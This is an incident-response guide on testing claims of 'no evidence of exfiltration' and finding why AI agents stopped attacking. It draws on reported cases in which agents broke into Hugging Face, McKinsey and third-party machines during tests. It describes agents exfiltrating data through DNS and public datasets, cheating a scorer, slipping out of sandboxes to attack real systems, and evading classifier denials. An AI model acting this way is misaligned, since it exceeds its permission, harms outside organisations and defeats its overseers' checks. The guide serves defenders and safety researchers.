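"No evidence found" is more reassuring when the search was more likely to find something. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that an agent altered a system. If their search would catch 80% of such changes and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If it would catch only 20%, the chance falls only to about 8%. Responders who report that they found no evidence should therefore also say which records they searched, what period those records covered and which kinds of change they would have missed.

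## Establishing whether data moved

An agent can leave every file in a system exactly as it was and still take copies of all of them, so investigators have to look for theft separately from tampering. For each set of data, they need to decide which of these descriptions fits:

- Reachable: the agent had access that would have let it read the data.
- Read: a system returned the data to the agent, or to code that the agent was running.
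- Staged: the agent put a copy in an intermediate place for later collection or use.
- Out of the owner's control: a copy exists that the owner can't delete or keep others from seeing.

An agent may read a table straight into its own sandbox without staging it anywhere. Staged data may still be on the owner's machines, so the location of a copy doesn't reliably show who controls it. OpenAI's agents put much of what they took in public datasets on Hugging Face's own servers, where anyone could download it. Deleting a dataset doesn't remove copies that other people have already made.

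Investigators can usually start by working out what data the agent could reach, because they only need to know its permissions and the flaws it could exploit. The total tends to be the largest figure in the investigation, and it is easy to mistake for the amount stolen.

### Why reading is already a transfer

When an agent reads a confidential file on a company's server, the tool sends the contents to the harness, which adds them to the model's context (the text the model works from) and normally saves them in the transcript. The contents are then on the operator's machines, whereas a person who reads a file on a screen may keep nothing. If another company hosts the model, the contents are on that company's machines too. When a Hugging Face server first returned its secrets on July 11, OpenAI had a copy at once, before any agent posted the credentials on the message board. Responders who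 find a successful read by an agent don't need further evidence that the data left.

The transcript may not contain all the data an agent's commands read or copied. Code running on the entered machine can count the records in a table and return only the number. A harness may cut a long reply short before it reaches the model. An agent can also download a file to its sandbox's disk without displaying it. The transcript then contains little more than the command, and the file may disappear with the sandbox. OpenAI's agents probably did this when they downloaded a 731 MB file, since that is far more than a model can take in at once.

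Transcripts also spread as monitoring systems process them, backups copy them, and investigators pass them on. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of their analysis, which would normally create new transcripts that quote the old ones. An operator can limit the exposure of stolen credentials by replacing each one with its hash before sharing any transcripts. Reviewers can still see that two agents held the same key. Hashing doesn't protect phone numbers, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match, so the operator should remove them altogether.

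It is harder to establish whether data entered a model's weights through training. The attack on Hugging Face came from evaluations, which do not change the weights. But in May, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face token it had found exposed online. This kind of training usually reinforces the text the model wrote, not the results its tools returned, but agents write credentials into their commands and sometimes copy data into their reasoning. A model seldom memorizes a string that appeared only once in its training data, but its developer would have trouble proving that it hadn't.

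### Showing that the operator's copies are gone

An affected organization will probably want the operator to delete its data, but the transcripts containing it are also the best evidence of what happened. A reasonable compromise is to keep one sealed copy, name the few people who can open it, set a date for deciding whether to destroy it, and delete all other copies.

The operator's word that it has deleted everything is weak evidence. A search that an outsider can watch is better. Suppose a stolen key, since revoked, appears in 40 known transcripts. Before deleting anything, the operator searches all its storage for the key. If the search finds only 31 of the 40, it isn't reliable enough to confirm a deletion. If it finds all 40 and another nine in backups and a reviewer's folder, the operator can delete all 49 and run the search again. A clean result is then fairly good evidence, although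 the search would still miss encrypted copies, images of the text and offline backups. The operator can at least list those backups and give their expiry dates.

Deleting copied data matters less for credentials, because replacing a key makes every copy of the old one useless, but there is no way to invalidate copies of customer records or source code.

### Where to look, and what each method misses

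Network logs that record how much data each machine sent are useful for ruling out large thefts. According to noze, Hugging Face used such logs to rule out bulk extraction from an internal database that the agents had read. Dubach points out that this finding covers only the nodes the company examined and does not mean that no data left the network. Some of the database's contents probably did leave, because OpenAI reports that the script its agents installed on Hugging Face's workers uploaded a limited set of database results whenever it started.

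Small thefts are hard to detect from traffic volume. If a server normally sends 50 GB a day, and that total varies by about 5 GB from day to day, a 16 MB archive is about 0.3% of the usual variation, and even a 731 MB file is only about 15%. Encryption hides the contents from anyone inspecting the traffic, and splitting a file evades alerts that look for single large transfers.

The destination may not look suspicious either. According to Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier quotes, the output of the agents' commands went through the company's own API into datasets on its platform. A rule that flagged traffic to unfamiliar addresses would have missed it. Hatagale also describes more than 100 single-use addresses at a public service for capturing web requests. Swarm traces found that the agents sent data in DNS requests, the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address. The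 data is part of the name being looked up, so a log of file transfers doesn't include it. A single lookup has room for a short password.

A search for text that looked like a credential could also miss the screenshots that OpenAI's agents used to fetch data, one of which contained cloud storage credentials.

A staging location can also be private. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face for both payload delivery* describes malware that compressed a victim's files and stored them in private Hugging Face datasets. Victims couldn't have found those datasets by searching the platform, so they would have needed Hugging Face's records.

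Storage and repository logs are more precise than traffic volumes because they can show which account downloaded which file. However, a download made with a forged token may look like the account owner's, and if a file is public, the log may record only the downloader's network address.

Finding a stolen file at a staging place is even better evidence that data moved, because investigators can compare it with the original, but failing to find one is usually much weaker evidence that none did. For example, the files in HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) come from two repositories and a period of 8 hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of the campaign. A significant portion is encrypted, and HiddenLayer couldn't read it. The initial break-in does not appear in the files, and the company rightly warns that this doesn't mean it never happened.

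Finding no victim data in a staging location is stronger evidence that none was stolen if all the stolen data would have gone there. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November the security company JFrog examined a malicious model that an AI agent had published on Hugging Face. Loading the model in a certain way would have sent the user's credentials to a location on Hugging Face. JFrog found the agent's API key and database password there, because the agent had tried the malware on its own machine, but found nothing from a real victim. The agent's credentials show that the malware worked and that JFrog was looking in the right place.

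Transcripts can show exactly what a system returned, but they end with the run. The script on Hugging Face's workers could keep uploading results after that, and any other agent could collect them. Some transcripts in that case also contained false tool results.

Thefts are also too rare for random sampling to find reliably. Hatagale counts 56 exfiltration actions, about 0.3% of the actions Hugging Face recovered, so someone who checked 300 recovered actions at random would have had almost a 40% chance of missing all 56. The count must use a fairly narrow definition of exfiltration, because every reply an agent received from Hugging Face's servers was data leaving the company.

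### What left Hugging Face

Most of the findings below come from OpenAI, which could see what its agents did with the data after taking it. HiddenLayer's files are separate evidence that secrets were exfiltrated.

| Data | How it moved | Best record of the movement | Could outsiders have collected it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four private code repositories | Agents downloaded them through Hugging Face's VPN on July 13 | Repository access log, matched with the VPN log and transcripts | Possibly, because agents then uploaded a bundle of the code to cloud storage |
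| 16 MB private archive | An agent encrypted it, split it into five parts and put them in a public dataset | The dataset's history, with the transcript that shows the encryption | Yes, in encrypted form |
| 731 MB private file | Agents downloaded it to the application on Modal, then to OpenAI's environment through Artifactory | Hugging Face's storage log, with Artifactory's request log for the later download | Perhaps from Modal, where the application required no login |
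| Rows from private datasets | One agent copied some into a public dataset; another read ten from a different dataset | The public dataset's history; for the ten rows, the transcript | Yes for the published rows; OpenAI reports no publication of the ten |
| Production secrets | Agents put them in public repositories and on their message board | The files themselves, which HiddenLayer retrieved | Yes, and HiddenLayer did |

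The repositories are the hardest case to settle. OpenAI's event table records the bundle's upload to Hugging Face's cloud storage at 00:50 UTC on July 13. To determine whether strangers could have taken it, responders need to check who had permission to open that location and whether its access log shows any downloads. Four minutes after the upload, the agents had one repository's full history. That history includes old versions of files, so it may still contain a password that a programmer deleted years ago. Responders therefore need to search the whole history, not only the current code, for credentials to replace.

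Encryption gave the 16 MB archive some protection from strangers, but they could have downloaded its five parts and waited for the key to turn up. The agents leaked at least one other key in their own logs. An affected organization shouldn't rely on an intruder's encryption to protect its data unless it knows who has had the key.

The agents used a forged token to download the same 731 MB file from a user's account twice, once to OpenAI's environment and once to a third party's application on Modal. The downloads add up to about 1.46 GB of traffic, but they exposed only one file. Both copies still need tracing. The operator controlled the copy in OpenAI's environment, but the other was in an application that the agents had already shown how to break into.

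Both the archive and the large file belonged to CyberGym, so they presumably came from the five customer datasets that Hugging Face says the agents accessed. The private rows may have come from those datasets too.

HiddenLayer's automated system collected the secrets without logging in to anything, which shows that outsiders could have done the same. One secret was a temporary cloud credential that Amazon issued at 18:01:45 UTC on July 11. The agents put it in a public repository two or three hours later, and it worked until 00:13 the next morning, so an outsider would have had roughly three to four hours to use it. HiddenLayer also found a database credential with no expiry date, which would work until someone replaced it. The company reported the credentials to the affected party and did not publish them.

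Hugging Face's malware checks had created another copy by sending all the files in the two repositories to VirusTotal, a service that scans files and shares them with subscribing researchers. HiddenLayer found the files still available there at the end of July. Responders who remove a public file should therefore also check which scanners, search engines and archives have already copied it.

None of this shows that a criminal took anything. The best place to look is Hugging Face's download logs for the public datasets, though investigators would first have to filter out downloads by the agents and by security companies.

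### Testing the words "no evidence of exfiltration"

A company can truthfully say that it has found no evidence of exfiltration after an exhaustive search, or because it kept no logs. The sentence carries weight only if all of these are true:

- The systems logged reads and downloads, with the account, the time and the amount of data, and not just logins and changes.
- The logs cover the agent's whole period of access, and the agent could not edit them.
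- Investigators searched every route out, including DNS and the company's own products.
- They decoded what they found, because a plain text search misses encoded secrets.
- If they know the operator, they had it search its transcripts and storage for the data.

Investigators can test their search by sending a harmless marked file out through each route the agent used. If the search doesn't find the file, it could have missed the agent's transfers too.

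Hugging Face's finding of no bulk database extraction does fairly well on this test because it specifies the size of theft that the search could detect. OpenAI makes a much broader statement, that the agents' activity had no impact on its customer data. That may well be right, but the agents read secrets from OpenAI's own systems on July 19, so the statement is only as reliable as the logs of everything those secrets gave access to.

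A better form of words includes the coverage:

The agent could read the customer table from 09:00 on March 3 to 15:00 on March 5. Database logs for that whole period show that it read 12 records. Network logs, which record any transfer above 50 MB, show none. The backup server held a second copy of the table but kept no log of reads, so the company does not know whether the agent read that copy.

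This wording is longer than "no evidence of exfiltration", and other people will shorten it. The period and the type of record should therefore be in the same sentence as the finding, where they are harder to drop. Even a careful statement can lose its limits when someone else summarizes it. In its summary of Hugging Face's timeline, noze says the intrusion did not affect customer or partner data, although the same article lists the five datasets that the agents accessed.

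### The McKinsey case

On February 28, 2026, an AI agent run by the security startup CodeWall found a way into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent itself had suggested the target, citing McKinsey's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities. Of more than 200 entry points in Lilli's public documentation, 22 required no login. One of them put part of each incoming request directly into a database command, so a specially written request could change what the command did. The agent learned more from each error message, and after fifteen attempts it was receiving live data.

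CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. It lists 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts, and describes the messages as "accessible without authentication". It also says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws, determine their scope and document them.

CodeWall notified McKinsey on March 1, and McKinsey closed the unprotected entry points the next day. CodeWall published its account on March 9. Two days later, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) said that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by the researcher or any other unauthorized party.

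Both accounts can be true, because a single query can return a count of 46.5 million messages without retrieving any of them. BeyondMachines' *Autonomous Agent Exploits SQL Injection in McKinsey AI Platform Lilli* reports that independent analysts noted CodeWall had published no screenshots or other proof, and asked whether its figures were row counts or retrieved records. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, finds the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope "not fully evidenced".

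Traffic volume could settle whether all 46.5 million messages were moved. At an average of 500 bytes each, they would total about 23 GB, a transfer that network logs should show. Traffic volume couldn't rule out the transfer of a small sample, since a hundred messages would total only 50 KB.

Some data left McKinsey, if CodeWall's account is accurate. The agent received at least one real employee identifier and read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall quotes what the model wrote in its chain of thought when the identifier appeared, so CodeWall evidently kept at least part of the transcript, and the identifier may be in it. McKinsey's statement doesn't contradict any of this, because it covers only client information. The two accounts come closest to conflicting over the search histories, which CodeWall says revealed what people were working on. At a consulting firm, that could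 easily include a client's name.

CodeWall says the database held the files' names and direct download links. According to ig.technology, McKinsey said the files were stored elsewhere and were never at risk. If so, the agent could have read 728,000 file names without being able to open any of the files. Checking whether the links worked without a login would settle this.

CodeWall's full transcript, with every query and reply, would largely establish whether data moved, particularly if McKinsey could match it with its own database logs. An outside firm should make the comparison, because CodeWall sells this kind of testing and benefits from a large figure, while McKinsey benefits from a small one. McKinsey would also want to know how long CodeWall is keeping the transcript and who can read it.

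An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) states both companies' claims more strongly than the evidence supports. It reports that the agent gained access to all 46.5 million messages, and it changes McKinsey's "no evidence" to "no client data was compromised". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* is more careful and attributes each claim to the company that made it.

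## Finding out why activity stopped

An agent may stop acting against a target because it has finished, run out of time, lost its access or decided to leave the target alone. The stop cause is the event that ended this activity. If the agent ran out of time while its stolen password still worked, the next run of the same test could use that password again, so responders need to revoke it at once.

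The reason an agent stopped also determines which control deserves credit. A company that believes its firewall ended an intrusion will rely on that firewall next time, even if the agent had only used up its token budget. The reason also limits what the operator can say about the model. In July, Anthropic cited the fact that the internal research model had stopped on its own as one reason for "cautious optimism", but its later tests suggested the model would usually have continued.

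### Stop causes and the records that show them

| Stop cause | Record that shows it | How activity could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Harness exited or crashed | Exit code (a number a program returns when it ends) and the time | The harness restarts the run |
| Timeout | Harness entry showing that the run reached its time limit | A new run of the same task |
| Spent token budget | Token count at the limit, with the end of the run | A new run, or a larger budget |
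| Refused request | The refusal in the transcript or the target's log, with no later success | Another route |
| Revoked credential | Time of the revocation, then failed logins with that credential | Another credential |
| Dead target | The target's own outage records, or failed connections from other places too | The target comes back, or the agent finds a new one |
| Operator's kill command | The command, who gave it, and the harness's record that the run then ended | Scripts the agent left behind, or a new run |
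| Completed task | An answer that the grader accepted, then the end of the run | A later task that leads to the same target |
| Change of course | A written decision, then actions that leave the target alone while access still works | The model changes its mind, or another run decides differently |

An exit code can be ambiguous. On Linux, 137 usually means that the program was forcibly killed, possibly by an operator or by the system when it ran short of memory. Investigators need the record of the kill command to tell which.

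Timeouts can be misleading in a similar way. A harness may have separate time limits for each command, the sandbox and the whole run, and the agent may continue after reaching either of the first two. Hugging Face's own account, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes short-lived environments that each started from scratch. The agent rebuilt its tools in every new one and continued.

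### A procedure for finding the cause

Investigators can start from three entries in the timeline: the agent's last successful action against the target, its last attempt, and the harness's record of how the run ended. They should do this for each run and each target.

1. Compare the last success with the last attempt. If the agent made later attempts and they all failed, it may have lost its access. The error messages, the target's logs and the times of any revocations should show whether a control or an outage was responsible.
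2. Check whether the agent kept trying. If it did, it was blocked and did not choose to stop.
3. Compare the last attempt with the end of the run. If the agent was still working on the target when the run ended, look in the harness's record for a time limit, a spent budget, a crash, a kill command or an accepted answer.
4. If the run went on but the agent left the target alone, check whether its access still worked. If so, read the transcript to find out whether it had finished there, found a more promising target or decided that it shouldn't be there.
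5. Look for anything that can act after the run ends, such as an installed script. If there is one, activity against the target may not have stopped.

Activity may have stopped for two reasons, because one event can end an agent's access and another can end its attempts. Suppose an agent reads a customer file at 10:00 and the company revokes the agent's password at 10:05. The agent tries that password and nine others until 10:40, and the run reaches its token budget at 10:41. Revoking the password protected the files after 10:05, but only the budget ended the attempts, so a new run might find a password that works.

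An agent's written decision to change course is not enough to show that it did. Mythos 5 published its package about 1,300 actions after writing that doing so on the real PyPI would not be okay.

### How Anthropic's four incidents ended

Anthropic described all four endings in its later assessment.

| Model | What it was doing near the end | Stop cause | Did the model choose to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
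| Mythos 5 | Preparing another malicious package | Timeout | No |
| Opus 4.7, in the run Anthropic studied most closely | Using its access to a real company's system | Dead target: the backend (the server side of the application) ceased responding | No |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Working inside a third party's systems | Spent token budget | No, though it had repeatedly tried to abort the task |
| Internal research model | Attacking systems near its original target | Change of course: it declared a real company out of scope | Yes, on this occasion |

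None of these accounts mentions a person stopping the agent. PyPI removed the first malicious package, but that didn't stop Mythos 5, which spent roughly its last 200 actions on a second one. If the session had lasted longer, the model would probably have tried to publish that package too.

Opus 4.7 lost access to the company's system at around action 1,960, but its run continued for about another hundred actions. Near the end it was still trying to work out which of the users it had found was the flag, so it kept using the stolen data after the attack had ended. Anthropic doesn't explain why the backend stopped responding. The company may have shut it down, the backend may have failed by itself, or the model may have broken it. The company's logs could show which. If the model was responsible, the outage is part of the damage.

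This is the only one of the four Opus 4.7 runs whose ending has been published, but Anthropic's July report found that none of the four stopped on the grounds that the company was real.

The internal research model recognized at action 1,238 that its target was a real company and, according to Anthropic, stopped attacking it immediately. The transcript continues for another 91 actions, to action 1,329. To confirm that the model stopped deliberately, investigators would check that it left the company alone during those actions and could still have accessed the company's systems.

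Losing access to its target can also lead an agent to start an intrusion. The internal research model worked on its assigned target until the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours, and then looked for it on the internet. The early Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable before it broke into anyone's systems. A harness should therefore check regularly that the target is still running and end the run if it isn't.

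### The early Opus 4.6 and its failed attempts to abort

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a capture-the-flag challenge when it accidentally gave its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. This made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model recognized the problem and used a command to abort the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times.

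After the first failed abort, the model looked for other permitted ways to reach the target. When these failed, it explored its surroundings and found a path to the internet. It then found a third party's machine that it could access, which it described as part of the exercise. A file on that machine contained a password that gave the model administrator access. The model then collected more credentials, changed system settings to make access easier, and read one person's personal information. It was still running when its token budget ran out.

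The model first tried to abort because the task had become impossible, before it had reached the third party. It later went back to work despite further attempts to give up, so these attempts don't amount to a change of course. In its reasoning, the model never questioned whether it had permission to attack these systems. Only about 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the systems belonged to an unrelated party. In one, it wondered whether an address belonged to a random server, and whether it could connect using a password hash it had captured.

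Anthropic's preliminary assessment is that this case is less concerning than the other three, largely because the model tried to abort. That seems fair, since a working abort command would probably have ended the run before it harmed anyone. But a model can still leave other people's systems alone even if it can't end its run.

A later experiment supports the idea that a working exit would have helped. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's transcript with new instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. When the replay started where the model discovered that its target was down, it gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started later, where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The rates may not carry over to Opus 4.6, which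 is a different model, but they suggest that an exit works best if the agent can use it as soon as the task fails.

The harness should log every request to abort and alert a person if a request fails. In January, that would have given Anthropic eight chances to notice that something was wrong.

Running out of budget also didn't reverse the model's changes to the settings, so the third party's system may have stayed easier to break into until Anthropic found the incident in August.

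### Three minutes on July 19

OpenAI recorded that an agent captured its flag at 17:34 UTC on July 19 and that responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The responders may have interrupted this agent, or it may already have finished.

A captured flag doesn't prove that the agent was finished. It may still have needed to submit the flag, and the harness may have let the run continue afterwards. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents earlier in July took at most four hours to find a universal way to cheat on the test, then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept it. The July 19 agent had less reason to continue, because it captured the flag by developing an exploit for the intended challenge.

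OpenAI also lists a cleanup at 17:11 that deleted storage and pods agents had created in its cluster. It doesn't say who did the cleanup. If the agents did, they may have finished with that part of the network before the responders acted.

The run that captured the flag most likely stopped because the agent had completed its task. The harness log could confirm this by showing that the grader accepted the answer and that the run ended before the kill command took effect. If the agent issued another command at 17:38, the responders probably stopped the run. In either case, the responders ended the other runs that were still active.

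Stopping the runs didn't remove all the access the agents had gained. An agent had created an administrator account on Artifactory at 16:48, and responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

### The last recovered action at Hugging Face

The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on July 13. Intelliway puts the agents' last commands at 13:37 and reports that the security team had already cut off access by the time of the final record. noze also places the last action after Hugging Face cut network access. Both summarize Hugging Face's timeline, and neither gives the exact time of the cut.

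Containment is the best explanation for why the agents lost access, as they don't appear to have withdrawn voluntarily. Intelliway reports that on July 13 the agents installed a program that would restart in each new sandbox, and changed network settings to try to get around blocks on outgoing traffic. It also reports that Hugging Face interrupted their escalation by shutting down the vulnerable part of its dataset service.

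The reason the agents stopped trying is harder to establish. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, so there was probably more than one cause. Some runs may have reached a time limit or spent their token budgets. Others may have reached their goal, since agents had downloaded a large CyberGym file the day before. Dubach noted in August that the public disclosures did not give the runs' stop conditions, and OpenAI's later technical report doesn't give them for these runs either. OpenAI probably didn't halt the runs deliberately, because it didn't yet know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

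The record may also have ended before the activity did. Hugging Face recovered logs from the agents' outside base during what it calls, in the summary Schneier quotes, its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". If it copied those logs at about 14:14, they would not show anything the agents did afterward. Hugging Face's own servers could have logged later attempts to get back in, but only if its network blocks let those requests reach a server.

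OpenAI's event table doesn't show when the agents stopped targeting Hugging Face, because it covers only key events. Its last July 13 entry about Hugging Face is from 00:54, and its last entry of any kind that day, at 09:16, concerns OpenAI's own Artifactory server.

To find out why the activity stopped, investigators would need a record of how each run still attacking Hugging Face on July 13 ended, the time of each block, and any refused requests that followed. If the agents kept trying until their runs ended, Hugging Face's containment held, but if most runs ended before access was cut off, containment explains less of the stop. The published evidence shows only that Hugging Face cut off access on July 13 and recovered no record of agent activity after 14:14 UTC. Why the agents stopped trying remains unknown.

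OpenAI's agents remained a danger after the intrusion ended. They were back in Artifactory on July 19, much as earlier agents had returned after the July 5 rebuild.

### What silence can show without transcripts

An affected organization usually sees only that the requests have stopped, which is consistent with every cause in the table. If it never noticed the intrusion, it won't know that any activity stopped.

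The last requests in the logs can suggest that some causes are less likely. If they all succeeded, the agent probably didn't stop because that system refused it, but it could have finished, run out of budget or moved on to another system. If they all failed, the agent had probably lost that way in. It may then have given up, or its run may have ended while it was still trying.

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' incident response team Unit 42, advises defenders to look for rapid switches between the web status codes 401 (valid login required) and 200 (success). These switches can show an agent trying one credential after another. If the log ends with a burst of 401s, the agent was probably still trying credentials shortly before its activity stopped.

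Timing can be stronger evidence. Suppose an agent has made requests every few minutes for 48 hours, then stops within two minutes of the company revoking a credential. If the run was equally likely to end at any moment in those 48 hours, the chance that it would end in that two-minute window is about 0.07%. But a company may make 20 such changes during an emergency, which raises the chance that the run happens to end within two minutes of one of them to about 1.4%. Responders should therefore record the time of every change they make, including those that seemed to have no effect.

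Later attempts to use the revoked credential would be even better evidence, because they would show that the agent was still active and that the revocation was keeping it out. If nobody tries the credential again, the company has little evidence about whether the revocation ended the activity or the agent stopped on its own.

The end of a run matters less if a person is directing the agents, because that person can start another. Unit 42 investigated a ransomware attack in which agents did in less than ten hours what it estimates would normally take people about two weeks. The agents left behind an 80-page report on the victim's security, which the attacker had told them to write. The report suggests that they had finished a job rather than simply lost access. The attacker could still have returned, because the agents had set up several overlapping ways back in.

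### Whether blocks hold

In the Unit 42 case, mandatory checks on code changes stopped the attacker from planting backdoors in the company's infrastructure code, but the attack continued. The attacker then used stolen cloud keys to run further operations on the company's own AI services.

Hugging Face's controls also stopped many individual actions. Intelliway reports that the controls denied 84 operations against a credential store, rejected a connection to a managed database and blocked a malicious build script. The agents still got 136 production keys from a single secret they could read. According to Hugging Face's account, as excerpted by skybrian-links, the agents switched channels when blocked and repeatedly returned to earlier leads.

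Anthropic examined what its models do after a denial by testing its auto-mode classifier on the transcripts of its first three incidents. Auto mode is a Claude Code feature in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs, unless an explicit rule already allows the action. If the classifier denies an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the user sees a dialog to approve or reject the action.

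Anthropic counted how many recorded actions the classifier would have denied, then ran a limited number of replays to see what each model did after a denial.

| Model | Actions denied | What it did after a denial | Average number of actions before three denials in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried similar actions, which the classifier blocked again | About 7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company, but continued reconnaissance | About 11 |
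| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack | About 3,100 |

The last column, which does not come from Anthropic, assumes that the classifier denies each action with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. On that assumption, it takes an average of (1 − *p*³) / ((1 − *p*)*p*³) actions to reach three denials in a row. Real denials probably cluster around the most obvious attacks, so the dialog could appear much sooner once an attack was under way. But the internal research model's whole run had only about 1,330 actions, so at a 7% denial rate the dialog might never have appeared.

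The low rate may be partly because the classifier is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. Anthropic suggests this model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise. The model's tendency to stop after a denial is of little use if the classifier seldom denies anything.

The classifier recognized most of Mythos 5's actions as dangerous, but the model kept trying, so each block had to stop repeated variations. The model made only fairly simple changes in the replays, and Anthropic believes that auto mode would broadly have stopped it, but acknowledges that it didn't test enough to know how often the model would get through.

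The classifier's denial prompted Opus 4.7 to leave the company alone, and the model did not look for a way around the denial. This response falls between a block and a change of course. Responders should record both the denial and the model's compliance, because readers told only that the model stopped may expect it to stop without a classifier too.

The percentages describe the original transcripts, in which every action went ahead. If auto mode had been running, the first denial could have changed what the agent did next, so the replays are better evidence about blocking than the percentages. In an unattended test, the dialog offers no protection unless the harness pauses the agent until a person answers.

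The classifiers that Anthropic uses to block hacking in its public models end a session after a single flag. In all three transcripts, they would have triggered on the instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, ending the runs before any attack. Anthropic doesn't use them in legitimate hacking tests because they would end those too. A practical compromise is a monitor that allows attacks on the assigned target but ends the run if the agent tries to reach anything else.

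Affected organizations can't end the agent's run, so they have to cut off every route they know about. Unit 42 recommends revoking credentials, ending login sessions, freezing automated build systems and isolating cloud accounts at the same time. If they take these steps one by one, an agent that is still running can use its remaining access to find another way in.

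## Testing whether the model changed course

Of Anthropic's four incidents, only the one involving the internal research model ended because the model decided to leave its target alone. A transcript can show that a model wrote that its target was real and then stopped, but not whether it would have continued without that thought or would have the same thought next time. An operator can test both by restarting the model from the stored transcript.

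### The run that ended at a real company

The model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, had to break into machines reached through a gateway. These machines were connected to the internet by mistake, so the model could get online by routing its traffic through them. For about 470 actions, the model worked as intended. At action 486, it found that its target had gone down in the automatic 24-hour shutdown.

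While looking for the target, the model reached the public internet and used roughly 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether the connection was real. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage location was missing, and one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which the model thought was too fast for a real connection. By action 628, it had decided it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

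The model then scanned the addresses around its old target and assumed the machines it found were other competitors' targets. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and inserted a script for controlling the machine remotely. While working through neighboring applications, it came across a real company's name. At action 1,238 it recognized the company as real, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it.

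Anthropic has described the trigger in two ways. In July, it wrote that the model had realized the machine it had broken into was in a cloud account unrelated to the challenge. Its September assessment emphasizes the company's name. Both clues may have contributed, and an operator can find out how much each mattered by removing it and rerunning the model.

### How resampling works

Restarting a model from a stored point many times, with or without edits, is known as resampling. It takes seven steps:

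1. Choose the point. To test a decision, start just before the model made it.
2. Restore the context. The model needs the text it had at that moment, including its instructions, earlier commands, their results and its own reasoning.
3. Make one edit, such as changing a company's name. Leave another copy unedited for comparison.
4. Let the model continue, and repeat this many times. A model's output depends partly on chance, so the same context can lead to different actions.
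5. Simulate the tool results. The model can't be allowed to attack the company again, so another AI model writes a plausible reply to each command.
6. Grade each continuation against a written rule, such as whether the model stopped attacking within ten actions. Another AI model usually does this too.
7. Compare the edited replays with the unedited ones.

If none of 25 replays ends with the model stopping, the model's true stopping rate could still be as high as about 11% (at 95% confidence). More replays without a stop would lower that limit.

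Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between versions than in any single percentage, because a grader that overcounts how often the model stopped will probably do so for both versions.

### Whether recognition caused the stop

Anthropic restarted the research model at action 1,238 and let it continue for up to ten actions. Anthropic also tried prefilling, which means writing the opening of the model's reasoning and letting the model continue from there.

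| Version | Replays in which the model stopped attacking |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.5% |
| Company's name and other details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Reasoning opens with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning opens by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning opens by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The neutral opening raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting even neutral text into the model's reasoning has an effect. The fair baseline for the 100% is therefore 14%. The difference is still very large, and it is good evidence that the model stopped because it had concluded that the company was real. But the conclusion Anthropic wrote for the model may have been firmer than one it would have reached by itself, so a more hesitant recognition might not have stopped it every time.

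The model rarely reached that conclusion. In about 94% of the unedited replays, it had the same evidence and kept going. Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped the first time by luck.

The model had misread similar evidence earlier in the run, when it deliberated at length about whether the internet was real. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from that deliberation individually to a separate copy of the model, which judged that 66% of the pieces pointed to the real internet. During the run, the model had counted only 31% as signs of a real system and 38% as signs of a simulation. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model decided in 75% of the replays that the internet was simulated, so its original mistake was typical.

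In another version, Anthropic replaced the mixed evidence with unambiguous signs that the internet was real. In every replay, the model did not attack those targets but looked for others that might be simulated. Recognizing that one company was real would therefore have protected that company, but the next would have been safe only if the model recognized that it was real too. The permitted way to abort worked better, because the model always used it soon after finding its target dead, before it had any reason to look elsewhere.

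### From ten actions to a hundred

A model that doesn't stop within ten actions may still stop later. Suppose it has a 5.5% chance of stopping in each window of ten actions, and that the windows are independent. The chance that it stops within *n* windows is then 1 − 0.945ⁿ. For 100 actions, or ten windows, the chance is about 43%. It passes 50% after roughly 120 actions and 95% after roughly 530.

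At the other extreme, the windows may be fully correlated, so that whatever keeps the model going in the first window keeps it going in all the others. The chance then stays near 5.5% no matter how long the run lasts. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

Many cases fall in between. Suppose the model never stops in half of the replays and has an 11% chance of stopping in each window in the other half. The average chance of stopping in the first window is still 5.5%, but the chance of stopping within 100 actions is about 34%. Replays of ten actions can't distinguish this case from the other two. Longer replays could, although the simulated tool results may become less believable as they go on.

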